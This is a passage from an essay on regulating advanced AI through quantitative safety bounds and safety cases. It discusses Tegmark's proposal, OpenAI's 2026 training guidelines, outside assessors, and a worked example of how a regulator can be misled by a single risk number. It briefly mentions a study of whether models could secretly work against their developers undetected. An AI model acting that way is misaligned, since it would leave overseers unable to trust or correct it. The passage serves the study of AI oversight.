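Tegmark made a more modest legal proposal in the same talk in which he said harm should be physically impossible. He said artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling a drug with no quantitative limits on its side effects is illegal in the United States.

The comparison with drug regulation is a good argument for making the developer produce the evidence, but it is less helpful for working out what that evidence would be. A drug company tests its product on people similar to the future patients, and if a rare side effect appears later, the regulator can withdraw the drug after the first cases. A Bayesian bound for an AI system working in many domains would depend much more on a model than a drug trial does, and the first serious failure might be irreversible. Drug regulators also approve a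 drug for particular uses, because a trial in adults may provide little evidence about its effects in children. Approving AI systems for particular uses would help prevent the bolder use that cancelled the gain in the earlier example.

Recent proposals in the AI industry have mostly concerned safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers of the most advanced systems to explain why their systems are safe enough. In its sketches of safety cases, Anthropic calls a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible", but says that a safety case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe.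 A conditional bound could therefore be one part of a safety case, with the rest arguing that the bound's assumptions are true.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each case, any of them could veto the run, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment.

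The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He also worried about relying on enumerating risks. This is another form of the missing-theory problem, because a list of risks with a safeguard for each doesn't cover a risk that nobody listed.

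By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had already introduced. It also described several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. In terms of the formula, the extra layers reduce the risk that remains when an assumption fails, provided they don't all depend on the same assumption.

None of this is the law Tegmark wanted. In October, US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices recommend outside auditors and advise organisations to start a run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. They let leadership decide how much risk is acceptable.

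OpenAI later proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), one measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is much easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe, but it isn't a safety bound, so someone would still have to argue that models below a given threshold are safe to build.

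### What to demand besides the number

Suppose a regulator requires a bound of at most 0.0001, and two water companies apply.

| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Bound | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Chance that the assumptions fail | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Risk if they fail | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Total risk | 0.0200 | 0.0014 |

The regulator would approve X and reject Y, although X is about 14 times as dangerous. To avoid this, the regulator has to ask about every term in the formula.

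It should therefore require each applicant to state its assumptions, its δ, and the period and number of actions the bound covers, because the risks of individual actions add up.

Next, the regulator needs evidence that the assumptions are true, preferably from people who don't work for the applicant. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team estimate the risk while another tries to show that it is higher, with several rounds of mutual criticism. They also suggest checking the same model's predictions about smaller, more common accidents. If the water company's theories predict ten small leaks a year and the inspectors find forty, the regulator has reason to distrust their predictions about bursts.

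Separate arguments for the same conclusion are especially valuable. The LHC's safety analysis gives three. The first is that tiny black holes would decay almost immediately. The second is that any that didn't decay would be unable to lose their electric charge, so if they were dangerous, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Earth. The third is that even if both points are wrong, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If the water company had two independent arguments, each with a 10 percent chance of failing, both would fail only 1 percent of the time, and the total risk would fall from 0.0021 to 0.0003. Two arguments that rely on the same survey of the pipe would give much less protection.

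The regulator should also ask what would limit the damage if the assumptions failed. A relief valve that cut the risk in that case from 0.02 to 0.002 would also bring the total down to about 0.0003. The approval should cover a stated use, and the company should have to apply again before it reduces inspections or gives the agent more control. Otherwise the risk may rise as soon as the company has its permit.

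### Convenient assumptions

One objection to Tegmark's proposal is that developers will choose whatever assumptions produce the required number, as banks had reason to do with value at risk. Developers could do this without intending to deceive anyone. Ord and colleagues warn of expectation bias, the tendency to reach the answer one hopes for, particularly when several models are available and all are known to be imperfect.

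The company can manipulate a cautious bound by raising α until an alarming theory drops out of the set, or by defining harm to exclude bursts under empty fields. It also has a reason not to look for new hazards, because a new theory that predicts a burst will usually raise the bound or leave it unchanged. A company that searches thoroughly may therefore report a higher bound than one that hardly searches.

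The threshold can be arbitrary too. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, criticises AI companies' safety policies for setting quantitative thresholds without rigorous justification. A law could repeat that mistake with more serious consequences, because companies would design their models to meet its threshold.

This is a strong objection to a rule based only on the number, but a weaker one to requiring a number at all, because a manager who only has to be satisfied with the risk has the same incentive, and outsiders have less to check. The regulator still shouldn't let the developer estimate the chance that its own assumptions fail, because the developer would have an incentive to bias that figure too. Outside assessors could give a range, and the regulator could decide using the upper end.

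OpenAI has begun to admit outside assessors, although not for this purpose. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that it signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026, and that their first assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. One, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can say how any removals affect its conclusions. However, thezvi points out that the assessors don't get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Those limits matter for estimating the chance of failure, because an assessor who sees only the documents the developer selects is less likely to discover what those documents omit.
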